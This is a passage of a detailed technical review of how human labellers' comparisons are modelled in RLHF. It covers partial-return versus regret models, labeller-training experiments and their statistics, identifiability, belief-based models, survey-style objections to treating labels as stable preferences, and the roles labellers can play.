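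The experiments also tested only short-term compliance. Subjects compared 50 pairs immediately after their training, whereas some tasks in Christiano and colleagues' study needed several hours of labelling. Nobody has shown that labellers would keep following the rule for that long, or that they would remember it the next day.

### Who remained in the sample

As in Knox and colleagues' study, the researchers removed subjects who failed a quiz about the game or ever preferred the worst possible ending. In the training and question experiments, they replaced those subjects with new recruits.

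| Group | Removed in the training experiment | Removed in the question experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 9 of 19 | 11 of 20 |
| Partial return | 9 of 19 | 9 of 18 |
| Regret | 1 of 11 | 13 of 22 |
| Total | 19 of 49 | 33 of 60 |

Nobody knows how many people failed in the display experiment, because the researchers lost the data through an error. In the question experiment, they could not find a tenth person for the regret group who passed. They settled for nine per group because they worried that the pool of available subjects might change if they kept recruiting.

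The conformance results therefore describe people who understood the game well. This suited the experiments, because it is hard to infer someone's preference model from their answers if they have misunderstood the rewards. But more than half of the participants in the question experiment did not qualify. A designer who uses ordinary labellers and cannot test their knowledge of the reward function should expect less conformance.

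The uneven removals in the training experiment are a separate problem. Random assignment made the groups comparable at the start, but they may have stopped being comparable when the researchers removed the subjects who failed the quiz. This removed nearly half of the control group, leaving only people who could pass after basic training. It removed hardly anyone from the regret group, perhaps because that group's longer lessons helped weaker subjects to pass.

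If weaker subjects also found regret harder to follow, the comparison would understate the benefit of the training. If the difference in removals came from chance, it would not consistently bias the comparison. The researchers could have checked by comparing everyone they assigned to each group, including those who failed.

### Ten people or five hundred answers

The significance tests treat every answer as a separate piece of evidence. But the 500 answers in each group of the training experiment came from only ten people. If one of them misunderstood the question, as many as 50 answers would be affected.

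A common correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. Nobody has reported ρ for these experiments. If ρ were 0.1, 500 answers from ten people would contain about as much information as one answer each from 85 people.

On that assumption, a rough calculation from the accuracy figures suggests that the gains of 22 and 26 points after training towards partial return would still be too large to attribute to chance, but the gains of 10 points from a new question and 7 points from training towards regret would not be significant. With a correlation of only 0.02, the effect of the question would remain significant. The display experiment had about four times as many people in each group, so its results depend less on a few individuals.

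Some of the published p-values for accuracy are also unreliable. For partial return in the transfer experiment, the summary table gives p < 0.01 but the appendix gives 0.049. A difference of 26 points between groups with about 500 answers each should produce a far smaller value than either. For training towards regret, the appendix gives 0.0025, but the published percentages and numbers of answers imply about 0.02, even before correcting for repeated answers. The effect sizes are therefore a better guide than the p-values.

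Researchers can avoid the problem by averaging each person's answers before testing for a difference. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) did this when testing whether people's answers depend on how capable they think the system is. Before labelling, one group watched a video of a simulated self-driving car driving safely, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving.

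People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen safe driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious one. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing.

This study had 46 people in each group, and its main effect was still modest. With nine or ten people per group, a test of this kind would detect only a large effect. The effect of training towards partial return might well have been large enough, but the smaller effects of changing the question probably would not have been.

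Averaging does not solve the problem of exclusions. Dandekar and colleagues kept 146 of their 259 participants after checks on attention, then removed another eight at random to make the groups equal. They also analysed only the answers people gave with extreme confidence. If watching a crash changes people's confidence as well as which clip they prefer, this filter could create or hide a difference between the groups.

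## Which model labellers should be asked to follow

Labellers can learn to follow partial return more easily than regret, but that doesn't necessarily make it the better model to teach. In the training experiment, subjects who had practised using partial return followed it much more closely than the control group, yet their answers still produced poor reward functions. Before training labellers, a designer therefore needs to know how much information about the reward function their answers would contain if they followed the model perfectly.

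The main test that Knox and colleagues use is identifiability.

### What identifiability requires

Suppose a labeller follows a preference model exactly and compares every possible pair of segments of a given length infinitely many times. A learning algorithm, given the model, then searches for the reward function and discount factor that best fit the answers. The model is identifiable if, for every task and segment length, every best fit has the same optimal policies as the labeller's own reward function.

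The test doesn't measure whether people could follow the model or how many answers a real learner would need. A model can pass if the learned reward function favours the right policies in the environment where it was learned, even if that function ranks mediocre policies in the wrong order or would favour the wrong route after a road closes. But if a model fails the test, even unlimited perfect answers may not show what the system should do.

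### Why regret passes

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. The proof has four steps:

1. With unlimited answers, the best-fitting reward function predicts the labeller's choices exactly, so it ranks all segments in the same order as the labeller does.
2. Regret is never below 0, and a segment has a regret of 0 only if every action in it is optimal. The segments at the top of the ranking are therefore the ones that contain only optimal actions.
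3. Together, these segments show every optimal action in every state.
4. The learned reward function has the same segments at the top, so it has the same optimal actions and the same optimal policies.

The proof only requires labellers to choose the segment with less regret more than half the time, and to favour neither when the regret is equal. It doesn't depend on the logistic formula, and a labeller who never makes a mistake also meets the condition.

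The second and third steps show why regret is so informative. A labeller who follows it has already worked out the best action in each state, and the learner gets this knowledge from their answers. This is useful when labellers are good at the task, but otherwise they are being asked for something they don't know. For example, a chess beginner can tell who won a game but often can't tell whether a particular move was good.

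### Partial return without noise

Partial return fails the test in three settings. In the first, labellers are perfectly consistent and always choose the segment with more reward.

Knox and colleagues give an example with a single decision. A safe action earns 0. A risky action has an equal chance of winning a prize or losing 10, and then the task ends. If the prize is 11, the risky action gains 0.5 on average and is better. If the prize is 9, it loses 0.5 on average and the safe action is better.

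A labeller who follows partial return ranks winning above playing safe, and playing safe above losing, whether the prize is 11 or 9, so the learner can't tell whether the system should take the risk. A labeller who follows regret would prefer the risky action when the prize is 11, even if it happened to lose, and the safe action when the prize is 9, even if the risky one happened to win.

The change in expected return fails here too, because it also scores how the risk turned out. Knox and colleagues use John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theory to explain the problem. Preferences between outcomes show only which outcome is better, while preferences between gambles also show how much better it is.

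Inconsistent labellers' mistakes provide some of the missing information, but sometimes very little. Under the logistic rule, a labeller would wrongly prefer playing safe to winning about 17 times in a million if the prize is 11, and about 123 times if it is 9. A designer would need tens of thousands of answers to notice the difference.

The same failure can occur without any randomness. Suppose an agent can leave a maze through an exit with a reward of −10, or by a detour of two steps with equal rewards. The detour is better if the reward for each step is −4, but worse if it is −6. A consistent labeller who sees one step at a time prefers a step of the detour to the exit in both cases, so the labels don't show which route is better overall.

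### Partial return in tasks of varying length

The second failure, the undetermined constant, affects any task that can take more or fewer steps, and it persists when labellers are inconsistent.

Suppose each move gives a reward of −1, a coin gives a reward of 1, and the goal is four moves away. The table shows what happens if the learner adds 2 to the reward for every step.

| | True rewards | With 2 added to each step |
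|---|---|---|
| Three moves, with a coin | −2 | 4 |
| Three moves, without a coin | −3 | 3 |
| Difference between these segments | 1 | 1 |
| Going to the goal in four moves | −4 | 4 |
| Wandering for 100 moves | −100 | 100 |

Partial return predicts that 73% of labellers will prefer the segment with the coin in either case. However, each move now has a reward of 1 instead of −1, so the best policy is to wander forever.

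Regret doesn't have this problem. If moving earned a reward, heading for the goal would be a mistake, and labellers who follow regret would prefer segments that avoid the goal.

The added constant is harmless if every path from a given state has the same number of steps, because it then raises all the totals equally. Researchers often make tasks run for a fixed time, and Knox and colleagues suggest that they may do so partly because of this weakness of partial return. A designer who can fix the length of the task has less reason to avoid partial return.

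### Partial return with one-step segments

The third failure concerns the discount factor. If a segment has only one step, its partial return is the reward for that step, so the discount factor has no effect.

For example, one action might give a reward of 1 immediately, while another gives nothing until a reward of 3 two steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 3 × 0.9² = 2.43, so waiting is better. With a discount factor of 0.5, it is worth only 0.75, so the immediate reward is better. A labeller who sees only the first step and follows partial return prefers the immediate reward in both cases.

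The designer can solve this by giving the learner the correct discount factor, but has to find it some other way. Answers based on regret do depend on the discount factor, even with one-step segments. Knox and colleagues' proof covers learners that don't know it in advance.

### With a limited number of answers

Identifiability is about what can be learned from unlimited data, so Knox and colleagues also compared the two models with realistic amounts. They generated 100 versions of the delivery game with different maps and rewards. In each one, a program labelled the same pairs of three-move segments twice, once by partial return and once by regret. Each learner then used the labels that matched the preference model it assumed.

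Regret led to near-optimal policies in more of the games at every dataset size, with or without noise in the answers. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in 86% of comparisons. However, the program always calculated regret correctly, which people can't be expected to do. The results therefore show the advantage of regret when labellers have no difficulty following it.

Labellers also seem to find regret more sensible than partial return. After the training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked subjects how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 in the regret group and 4.2 in the partial return group. In the transfer experiment, the averages were 6.6 and 4.8. People can evidently label 50 comparisons by a rule they only half agree with, but they may be less willing to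 follow one for a whole day.

### Why trained labellers gave poor reward functions

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think the undetermined constant explains why training towards partial return produced poor reward functions. The delivery game can end early, so the learner needs the right kinds of comparison to find the constant. The researchers deliberately included such comparisons in the display experiment, but in the training experiment they used random moves to imitate ordinary data collection.

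The useful comparisons pair a segment that ends early with one that continues. Suppose the learner adds a constant c to the reward for every step. A van that reaches the destination on its first move scores 50 + c, because steps after the end earn no reward. A van that makes three ordinary moves scores −3 + 3c. Labellers nearly always prefer the van that reached the destination, and the model gives this preference a higher probability when c is lower.

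Collisions have the opposite effect. A van that hits a sheep on its first move scores −50 + c. Labellers prefer the van that is still driving, and the model predicts this more confidently when c is high. The learner needs both kinds of pair, since either kind alone pushes c in only one direction.

The 500 pairs in the training experiment included 72 in which one segment ended early. If most of these were collisions, they would have pushed the constant up, towards a reward function that favours driving forever. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't give the proportions, but the way they tested their explanation fits this account. They added 50 pairs to each group's data. In each new pair, one van reached the destination in fewer than three moves and the other was still driving after three. A program labelled these pairs by partial return, using the true rewards.

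With the extra pairs, the learner that assumed partial return found near-optimal policies more often for all three groups and at every batch size. The learner that assumed regret did about as well as before, as expected if the pairs helped mainly by fixing the constant.

A designer who didn't know the rewards could not generate these labels, but could ask people for them. Almost anyone would prefer a completed delivery to three more moves along the road.

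The missing pairs are probably not the whole explanation. The question experiment drew on the same set of pairs, yet the partial return group's answers led to near-optimal policies more often than the control group's did. With only nine or ten people per group, some of the difference between the two experiments may be due to chance. Even so, a designer who chooses partial return for a task that can end should show labellers early successes and early failures, rather than rely on random segments to include enough of both.

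### Judging decisions and judging outcomes

The choice between models also depends on what the designer wants to learn. In the lottery example, judgements of outcomes show that a prize is worth having, but not whether the ticket is worth its price. Judgements of decisions show that the ticket is a bad buy, but a reward function that gives the prize no value would also fit them. A system trained on that reward function would refuse a ticket however good the odds were.

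Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who propose collecting a dataset of each kind, leave the method of combining them to future research. A learner could look for a single reward function that fits both, using partial return to predict one and regret to predict the other:

total loss = loss(r, outcome answers) + loss(r, decision answers)

Each term is the usual cross-entropy loss with its own preference model. The learner would probably also need a separate scale for each dataset, because people may judge outcomes more consistently than decisions.

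In the lottery example, the outcome answers would show that the prize is worth more than the price of the ticket. The decision answers would show that it is worth less than 1,000 times the price, because otherwise a one in a thousand chance would be a good buy. The designer could narrow this wide range by asking about tickets with different odds. If a labeller approves of buying at odds of 1 in 50 but not at 1 in 200, the prize is worth between 50 and 200 times the price.

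The second dataset could also supply the constant that partial return leaves undetermined, because regret depends on whether finishing the task is better than continuing.

The proposal requires labellers to keep the two kinds of judgement separate. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can make either kind and that training or the interface can influence which one they make. The tunnel experiment was the closest test of this, and neither of its questions made labellers conform significantly more to the model it targeted. Designers would probably need clearer questions or some training for labellers before they could treat the two datasets as different kinds of evidence.

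### When the agent won't act perfectly

Regret also has a weakness as a target, because it measures each action as if the agent will act optimally afterwards, which trained systems rarely do.

Dandekar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road away from it. A labeller who follows regret prefers the cliff road because it is better for a perfect driver, and the car learns to take it. But the car may go over the edge if it can't copy the driving in the clip exactly, and even if it copies the clip well, it may drive badly on the stretch that follows. The labeller should therefore have preferred the longer road.

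Dandekar and colleagues propose a belief-based preference model, in which labellers judge each action by what they expect this particular agent to do next. Let b be the policy that the labeller believes the agent will have after training. The score of a segment is:

f(σ) = Σ γᵗ [ Q_b(sₜ, aₜ) − V_b(sₜ) ]

Here V_b(s) is the total reward expected from state s if the agent follows b, and Q_b(s, a) is the total expected if it first takes action a and then follows b. The score goes into the logistic rule as before. If the labeller believes the agent will be perfect, the model becomes the regret model.

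They reduce the cliff to a simple game. A safe action earns 0. A risky action leads to a state where the agent must make one more choice, which either wins or loses. Winning is worth 1 and losing −1, with no discounting. The labeller sees only the first action.

| What the labeller expects of the agent | Average result of the risky action | Probability of preferring it |
|---|---|---|
| It always makes the winning choice | 1 | 0.73 |
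| It makes the losing choice half the time | 0 | 0.50 |
| It makes the losing choice 80% of the time | −0.6 | 0.35 |

The labeller wants the same thing in every row. If they overestimate the agent, they may steer it towards a risk it can't handle. If they underestimate it, they steer it towards the safe action, and it misses a win it could have had.

### What labellers ought to believe

Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief by the policy it leads to. At least one of the possible labellings of a fixed set of segment pairs leads to the best policy that training can produce from those pairs. The ideal belief is one that would make a labeller give those labels.

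If answers are unlimited and noiseless and the agent can learn any policy, labellers should assume that the agent will be perfect, and regret is the right target. Dandekar and colleagues' objection therefore applies when data are scarce or noisy, or when the agent can't learn the best policy. Most real projects have at least one of these problems.

The ideal belief is a theoretical reference point, and Dandekar and colleagues don't propose that designers calculate it. To calculate it, a designer would need to know what training will produce before collecting the answers used in training.

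They do prove a limit on the harm that a wrong belief can cause. The theorem covers one-step segments in a task where the learner treats every action in every state separately. Suppose the labeller's belief about the value of one action in one state differs from the ideal by δ. The expected total reward of the trained policy then falls short of the best achievable by at most:

loss ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

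In rough outline, an error of δ can reverse a comparison only if the two actions differ in value by no more than δ. The agent may then take the worse action each time it visits that state, and lose up to δ each time. In the worst case the agent is in that state at every step, so the discounted number of visits is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ).

If δ is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the loss is at most 10. The usefulness of this limit depends on the scale of the rewards. In a task where each step earns between 0 and 1, no policy can collect a discounted total of more than 10, so the loss could not exceed 10 anyway. The limit would be more useful in the delivery game, where success earns 50 and a collision loses 50. Dandekar and colleagues extend the analysis to labellers who are wrong about several actions.

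### Testing the belief-based model

Dandekar and colleagues tested the theory on simulated labellers in a grid world. They varied what the labellers believed about the agent and compared the resulting policies. Labellers who assumed a perfect agent often did not produce the best policy, and the best policies usually came from beliefs close to the ideal.

The exception was at a noise level of 0.1, where the belief that matched the agent did not produce the best policy. Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as the one with the best results, but they also describe it as an accurate belief about what the agent can do. The exception may be due to chance, but it suggests that the belief with the best results is not always the accurate one. If so, telling labellers the truth about the agent would usually help but would not guarantee the best policy.

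Their driving study provides some evidence that people take an agent's ability into account. People who had watched a video of the car crashing preferred more cautious driving than those who had watched it drive safely. Under the strict regret model, the videos should have made no difference, because labellers would always assume perfect driving after the clip they were judging.

The result only modestly supports the belief-based model, because a crash may make people more cautious by bringing danger to mind, whatever they believe about the car. The study also measured people's preferences, not the policies a car would learn from them, so it can't show whether the more cautious answers were better.

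The belief-based model also lacks the property that makes regret identifiable. The proof for regret relies on optimal segments always ranking highest. When a labeller expects the agent to make mistakes, the segments that improve most on that expected behaviour rank highest instead, and an action that would be best for a perfect agent can rank below a safer one. The labeller's answers then reflect what suits a limited agent. This may be exactly what the designer needs for that agent, but it could be wrong for a more capable one.

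### Whose behaviour comes next

Another objection to regret, raised in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025), is that learning from it treats all behaviour as if it came from an optimal policy, whereas real datasets mix good behaviour with bad. If two segments turn out differently because one policy was worse, the learner may wrongly attribute the difference to chance in the environment. The paper proposes recording which policy produced each segment and measuring regret against what that policy would go on to achieve.

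*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the objection and divides this kind of regret into two parts. One depends on how likely the optimal policy is to produce the same output, and the other on how far later behaviour would continue to depart from that policy.

Suppose a clip shows a car turning correctly onto the cliff road, but the driver would have crashed a minute later. Ordinary regret gives the clip a perfect score because the turn was right for a perfect driver, but regret measured against the driver's own policy gives it a poor score.

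These proposals differ mainly in what labellers should imagine after the clip ends:

| Target | What the labeller should assume |
|---|---|
| Partial return | Nothing after the clip counts |
| Regret | The agent acts perfectly from then on |
| Regret against the recorded policy | Whoever was acting in the clip carries on in the same way |
| Belief-based model | The agent acts as the labeller expects it to after training |

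The third option is hard for labellers to follow from a clip of one or two seconds, which shows little about how the driver would continue. They would need to see more of the driver's behaviour or be given a description of it.

The question "Which path reflects better decision-making?" leaves open which of these drivers labellers should imagine. A designer who wants answers based on regret could tell them to assume perfect driving after the clip. The resulting reward function could still be useful when the car improves. If the car has to go on the road soon, it may be safer to tell labellers about its known faults, such as a tendency to drift out of its lane. Their answers would then depend on how well they expect the car to drive, so the designer would have to collect new ones once the fault was fixed.

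## The objection that the question helps to make the preference

Improving the preference model and shaping the answers both assume that labellers already have a reward function to infer. A third view treats labels as survey answers. Labellers may have no fixed preference between two segments until someone asks for one, and the wording, the display and the order of the options may then help to produce it. If so, a more accurate model or better-trained labellers might still not reveal what people want.

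Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept much of this view. They describe judgements in RLHF as survey measurements rather than observations of stable preferences, and preference modelling as a form of survey design. They cite *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026), which shares an author with their own paper.

### Labels as survey answers

D'Alonzo and colleagues compare RLHF with survey research, because researchers collect, filter and combine people's judgements, and with content moderation, because those judgements determine which outputs a system may produce. Companies tell labellers in advance what counts as good behaviour, then filter out or merge their disagreements.

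They find that current practice falls short of survey standards for construct validity (whether a question measures what the researcher intends), for defining the population that labellers represent, and for combining and interpreting answers. They base this on a critical reading of the technical reports, system cards and product documentation that OpenAI has published since 2017. These documents can show how a company describes its methods, but not whether its labellers have stable preferences.

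Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, take up that second question. They identify three assumptions behind the standard method:

1. Each labeller has a preference about the response in front of them.
2. The labelling task captures that preference.
3. Combining the answers of labellers who disagree recovers the true signal.

Other researchers have challenged the third assumption, so Ghafouri and colleagues concentrate on the first two. One reason to doubt them is that people answer questions they have no opinion on, either to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. In 1964 Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were only weakly correlated. Later studies found that the pattern of answers changes a lot when a survey offers "I don't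 know".

### Preferences that depend on how one asks

People may also form a real preference, but only while answering. In the classic demonstration, published in 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first gamble when they compared the two directly, but put a higher price on the second when they valued each one separately.

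For example, someone might choose a 90% chance of winning 4 over a 30% chance of winning 12, yet ask for more money to give up the second. Both gambles are worth 3.6 on average. The usual explanation is that people pay more attention to the chances when choosing and to the amounts when pricing.

In the earlier lottery example, a labeller judged the winning ticket a good outcome and buying it a bad decision. Those judgements answered different questions, and one reward function could account for both. In the experiment, however, both questions are about which gamble is worth more to the same person, and the answers conflict. A learner would rank the first gamble higher if it collected comparisons and lower if it collected prices.

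The case for shaping feedback to fit a preference model depends on labellers already having the preferences they report. A designer could check this by collecting judgements of both outcomes and decisions and fitting a single reward function to them. If the function fits each set of answers well separately but cannot fit both together, labellers may be forming a different preference for each question. The designer would first need to rule out that they had misunderstood one of the questions.

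Unstable answers can still contain information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who prefers A to B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A, and that a learner can reasonably train on it. The logistic rule would represent this as a difference of about 1.1 between the scores of A and B. But it would give the same difference for a labeller who always picks the option on the left, if A appeared there three times out of four.

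### How unstable the labels are

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such instability in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is. Both use scales of about 100 points. The researchers compared ratings that the same person gave to similar items and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent.

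| Dataset | Pairs of similar items | Inconsistent pairs | Median labeller's inconsistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 20% | 56% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 36% | 37% |

In the last column, the typical PRISM labeller appears to have contradicted themselves more often than not. However, the overall rate was only 20%, so at least about two-thirds of the pairs must have come from labellers who contradicted themselves less often than the typical labeller. The median probably depends on labellers who each rated only a few similar items.

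In 44 of the PRISM cases, someone had given different ratings to the same prompt and response. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one case of constructed preference, a person gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers suggest that the answer could seem either balanced or evasive, depending on what the person had in mind.

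These numbers describe only cases that the researchers selected for being inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues classify an inconsistency as a non-attitude partly because the content gives no plausible basis for a preference, so it is unsurprising that every inconsistency about generic content fell into this group. A labeller could still have had a reason to rate the same greeting differently, such as a better or worse reply beside it.

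In PluriHarms, three pairs of prompts had the same meaning but different wording. In 17% of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave the maximum rating to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and ignore its alarms, but gave 0 to a request to maximise the reactor's power while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues consider the two requests equally dangerous. The labeller may have read the second as an ordinary engineering question.

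The 36% in the table is less informative because it also covers four pairs in which the researchers expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful. Only 31 of the 392 observations on those pairs went clearly in the wrong direction, so many of the "inconsistent" ratings in the total were probably differences the researchers considered correct.

### What filtering changes

Removing inconsistent labellers can change the labels. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that doing so reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half of the labellers had rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average.

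The paper's abstract presents the 13-point difference as the effect of filtering, but the analysis reports it as the gap between the more and less consistent halves. If both halves contributed the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgements, but there is another possible explanation. A severe labeller who rates nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 cannot contradict themselves by 15 points, so they will look consistent whatever they think. Filtering would then remove lenient opinions along with careless answers. It would also help to know how many verdicts change when a researcher removes the same number of labellers at random, since the majority in a small group can easily change.

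The researchers found that demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little of the inconsistency, and that it persisted among people who had passed attention checks. This makes it less likely that a few careless people or one social group caused it. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than another. Their argument is strongest for judgements about harm, political neutrality or emotional support. It is weak for the delivery game, where every subject knew that reaching the destination earned 50 points and so had something definite to report. The game therefore cannot test the survey view that people may have no definite preference to report, because the researchers gave subjects a basis for one.

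### Why consistency is not enough after training

Ghafouri and colleagues treat stability as a sign that a preference is genuine. People with a genuine preference should give similar answers on different days and to different wordings of a question, act in line with those answers, and hold related attitudes consistent with them.

Shaping would make the first of these signs harder to interpret. A labeller who has learned to add up the points in a segment can give the same answer next week, but that stability may come from the rule rather than a settled preference. High conformance therefore doesn't resolve the survey objection. A designer would need to ask questions the training did not cover, such as which of two behaviours the labeller would want from the system. If the learned reward function could not predict those answers, the rule might have removed something important.

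But a rule can help when labellers interpret a question differently. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, one person takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each may apply their own meaning consistently, so repeating the question will not reveal the difference, but a more precise question could reduce it. The survey view doesn't rule out shaping, since survey designers also revise questions that people misunderstand.

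### Whether shaping leaves wants untouched

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend to leave the labeller's reward function alone, but they did not measure whether anyone's own values changed.

Their closest evidence is how often subjects agreed with the rule they had learned. In the original game, the average was 4.2 out of 7 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. In the new game, it was 4.8 for partial return and 6.6 for regret, a statistically significant difference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report no test for the original game, but their published averages and variances imply a p-value of about 0.002. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the differences, even with only ten people in each group.

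Most of the partial return group's answers matched a rule that the group only half agreed with, so some subjects evidently chose paths they did not think were better. They may still have been sincere, because the question on the screen was which path had the highest score so far. Someone can correctly report that the left path has more points and still think the right path is better.

A learner that assumes partial return uses such an answer correctly, as information about the points in each segment. The error would be to treat the same answer as a statement of which path the person preferred overall.

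The low rating is also mildly reassuring. If the training had persuaded subjects to care only about immediate points, they would probably have agreed with the rule more often. But nobody asked their opinion beforehand, so the training may still have shifted it somewhat toward the rule. The high rating for regret is ambiguous too, because subjects may have judged paths that way all along or the training may have convinced them to.

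The assigned rewards limit the conclusions one can draw from these ratings. The subjects' goal was to get the highest total score for the van. For that goal, the regret rule is correct, while the partial return rule leads to the worse path whenever later gains or losses outweigh the points on the screen. Subjects who disagreed with partial return may have noticed this. Their disagreement was about how to reach a goal that someone else had chosen.

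A nurse who compares two ways of giving a patient bad news has views about the goal itself. The game cannot show whether she would follow a rule she disagreed with, ignore it, or come to accept it. To find out, researchers could ask people to compare behaviour in a task they care about, train half of them to use a rule, and ask everyone an open question some weeks later. A difference between the groups would suggest that the training had affected more than the comparisons it was meant to shape.

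### People who know they are training an AI

No study of preference models has run that test, but *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) looked at a related kind of persistence. It used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Subjects responded to offers from people or from an AI, and some knew that their choices would train an AI to make offers.

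The five experiments each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, with payouts ranging from $1 to $6, according to WashU, the researchers' university. People who thought they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when this cost them money. They did so whether or not they could benefit from the AI's training.

The researchers then invited participants to play again and told them their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still behaved differently. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit.

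This result makes it harder to assume that labellers can put a rule aside when a session ends. The participants adopted a way of answering for one purpose and kept it after that purpose was gone. They may have come to value fairness more, but habit or a wish to seem consistent could produce the same behaviour. Nobody taught them a rule, so the effects of training labellers in partial return or regret might be more or less persistent.

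The participants' motives are also unclear. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, says in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that the team did not ask about them. He thinks the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that participants may not have thought much about the AI's future behaviour.

In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) examined this possibility in three more experiments. This time the AI would learn how to respond to offers in a later session, in some cases including offers from the participants themselves. A participant who wanted to earn as much as possible could accept unfair offers now, and so teach the AI to accept such offers later. But participants rejected them, which Treiman and colleagues interpret as a sign of intuition rather than deliberation. Participants could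 also have thought carefully and decided that fairness was worth the money.

Whether the change in behaviour is a distortion depends on what the labels are for. Treiman and colleagues regard it as a problem for systems that are supposed to learn unbiased human preferences. But a designer might want these answers because they reflect how people think an AI ought to behave.

### Three roles for labellers

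*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for labellers. In the first, extension, they apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. Designers can overrule labellers freely, because the aim is to reproduce what the designers would have said.

In the second role, labellers provide evidence about a fact, such as whether a medical answer is correct, or about what a community believes or prefers. Designers who disagree with the labellers have a reason to reconsider, because the labellers may know something the designers don't.

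In the third role, labellers have authority. Their decision counts because of who they are, even if nobody can prove it correct. Coyne does not think a single paid worker has authority over a company or the public. A group may gain some authority if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the company agrees to respect its decisions. He compares such a group to a small legislature.

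Different questions suit different roles:

| Coyne's example | Role | Whom to select |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral | Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would |
| Whether advice on a medicine's dose is correct | Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge |
| Whether repeating offensive words from popular music is offensive | Evidence about a community's views | People who represent the community or know its views |
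| Whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer | Authority | A random, representative group |

Coyne's roles concern whose judgement counts, whereas a preference model describes how people turn their judgements into comparisons. A designer may be able to choose how labellers make comparisons without taking over their judgements. In the coin example, the designer can tell labellers to count only what happens in the clip without telling them what a coin is worth.

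The separation is less clear when the choice of model settles something people disagree about. If a car takes a dangerous shortcut and arrives safely, a designer who asks about outcomes credits the car for its luck, while one who asks about decisions does not. Labellers who care how much risk the car takes may reasonably want a say in which question they answer.

### When each role permits shaping

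Shaping is easiest to justify when labellers are meant to apply the designers' judgement. The designers can choose any rule and train labellers to follow it, and a low agreement rating is only a practical problem. Coyne's clearest example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 language model. The researchers stated that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they favoured labellers who agreed with them. Designers who take this approach have to accept responsibility for the result and cannot present it as the public's choice.

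When labellers provide evidence about facts, a designer can reasonably shape their answers to help them use what they know. For example, asking a pharmacist whether a dose is correct is better than asking which answer sounds more reassuring. But a rule for answering is harmful if it makes labellers leave out relevant knowledge, as partial return would in the earlier example of the car speeding towards a wall. Training all labellers the same way can also give them the same blind spot, and adding more labellers with that training will not average it out.

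Designers need more restraint when they collect labels as evidence of a community's views. An instruction may clarify the question, but it should not push people towards an answer. If people understand the rule in the instruction and still disagree with it, the labels they give under it no longer measure which behaviour the community considers better. The labels may still measure something narrower, such as which behaviour has the better immediate result, and a designer can use them for that.

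Designers also need to take more care over whom they exclude when a survey asks about people's own values. The delivery game experiments removed anyone who ever preferred the worst possible ending. This was reasonable because everyone had been assigned the same goal, so such an answer suggested a misunderstanding. In a survey of values, the same filter could remove people for holding an unusual opinion. Designers can exclude people who fail to understand the question, but should not treat disagreement with the expected answer as proof that someone misunderstood.

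Labellers with authority need the most independence. Coyne argues that designers undermine this independence when they select people who agree with them, calibrate labellers with worked examples, or overrule unwelcome answers. He therefore considers it inconsistent to combine authority with extension.

Worked examples and corrections were central to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' training. But in their transfer experiment, subjects received corrections only in the delivery game, before they labelled a different game. A designer could do the same with labellers with authority, who would practise the rule on a game with invented points. Nobody would correct their judgements about the real system.

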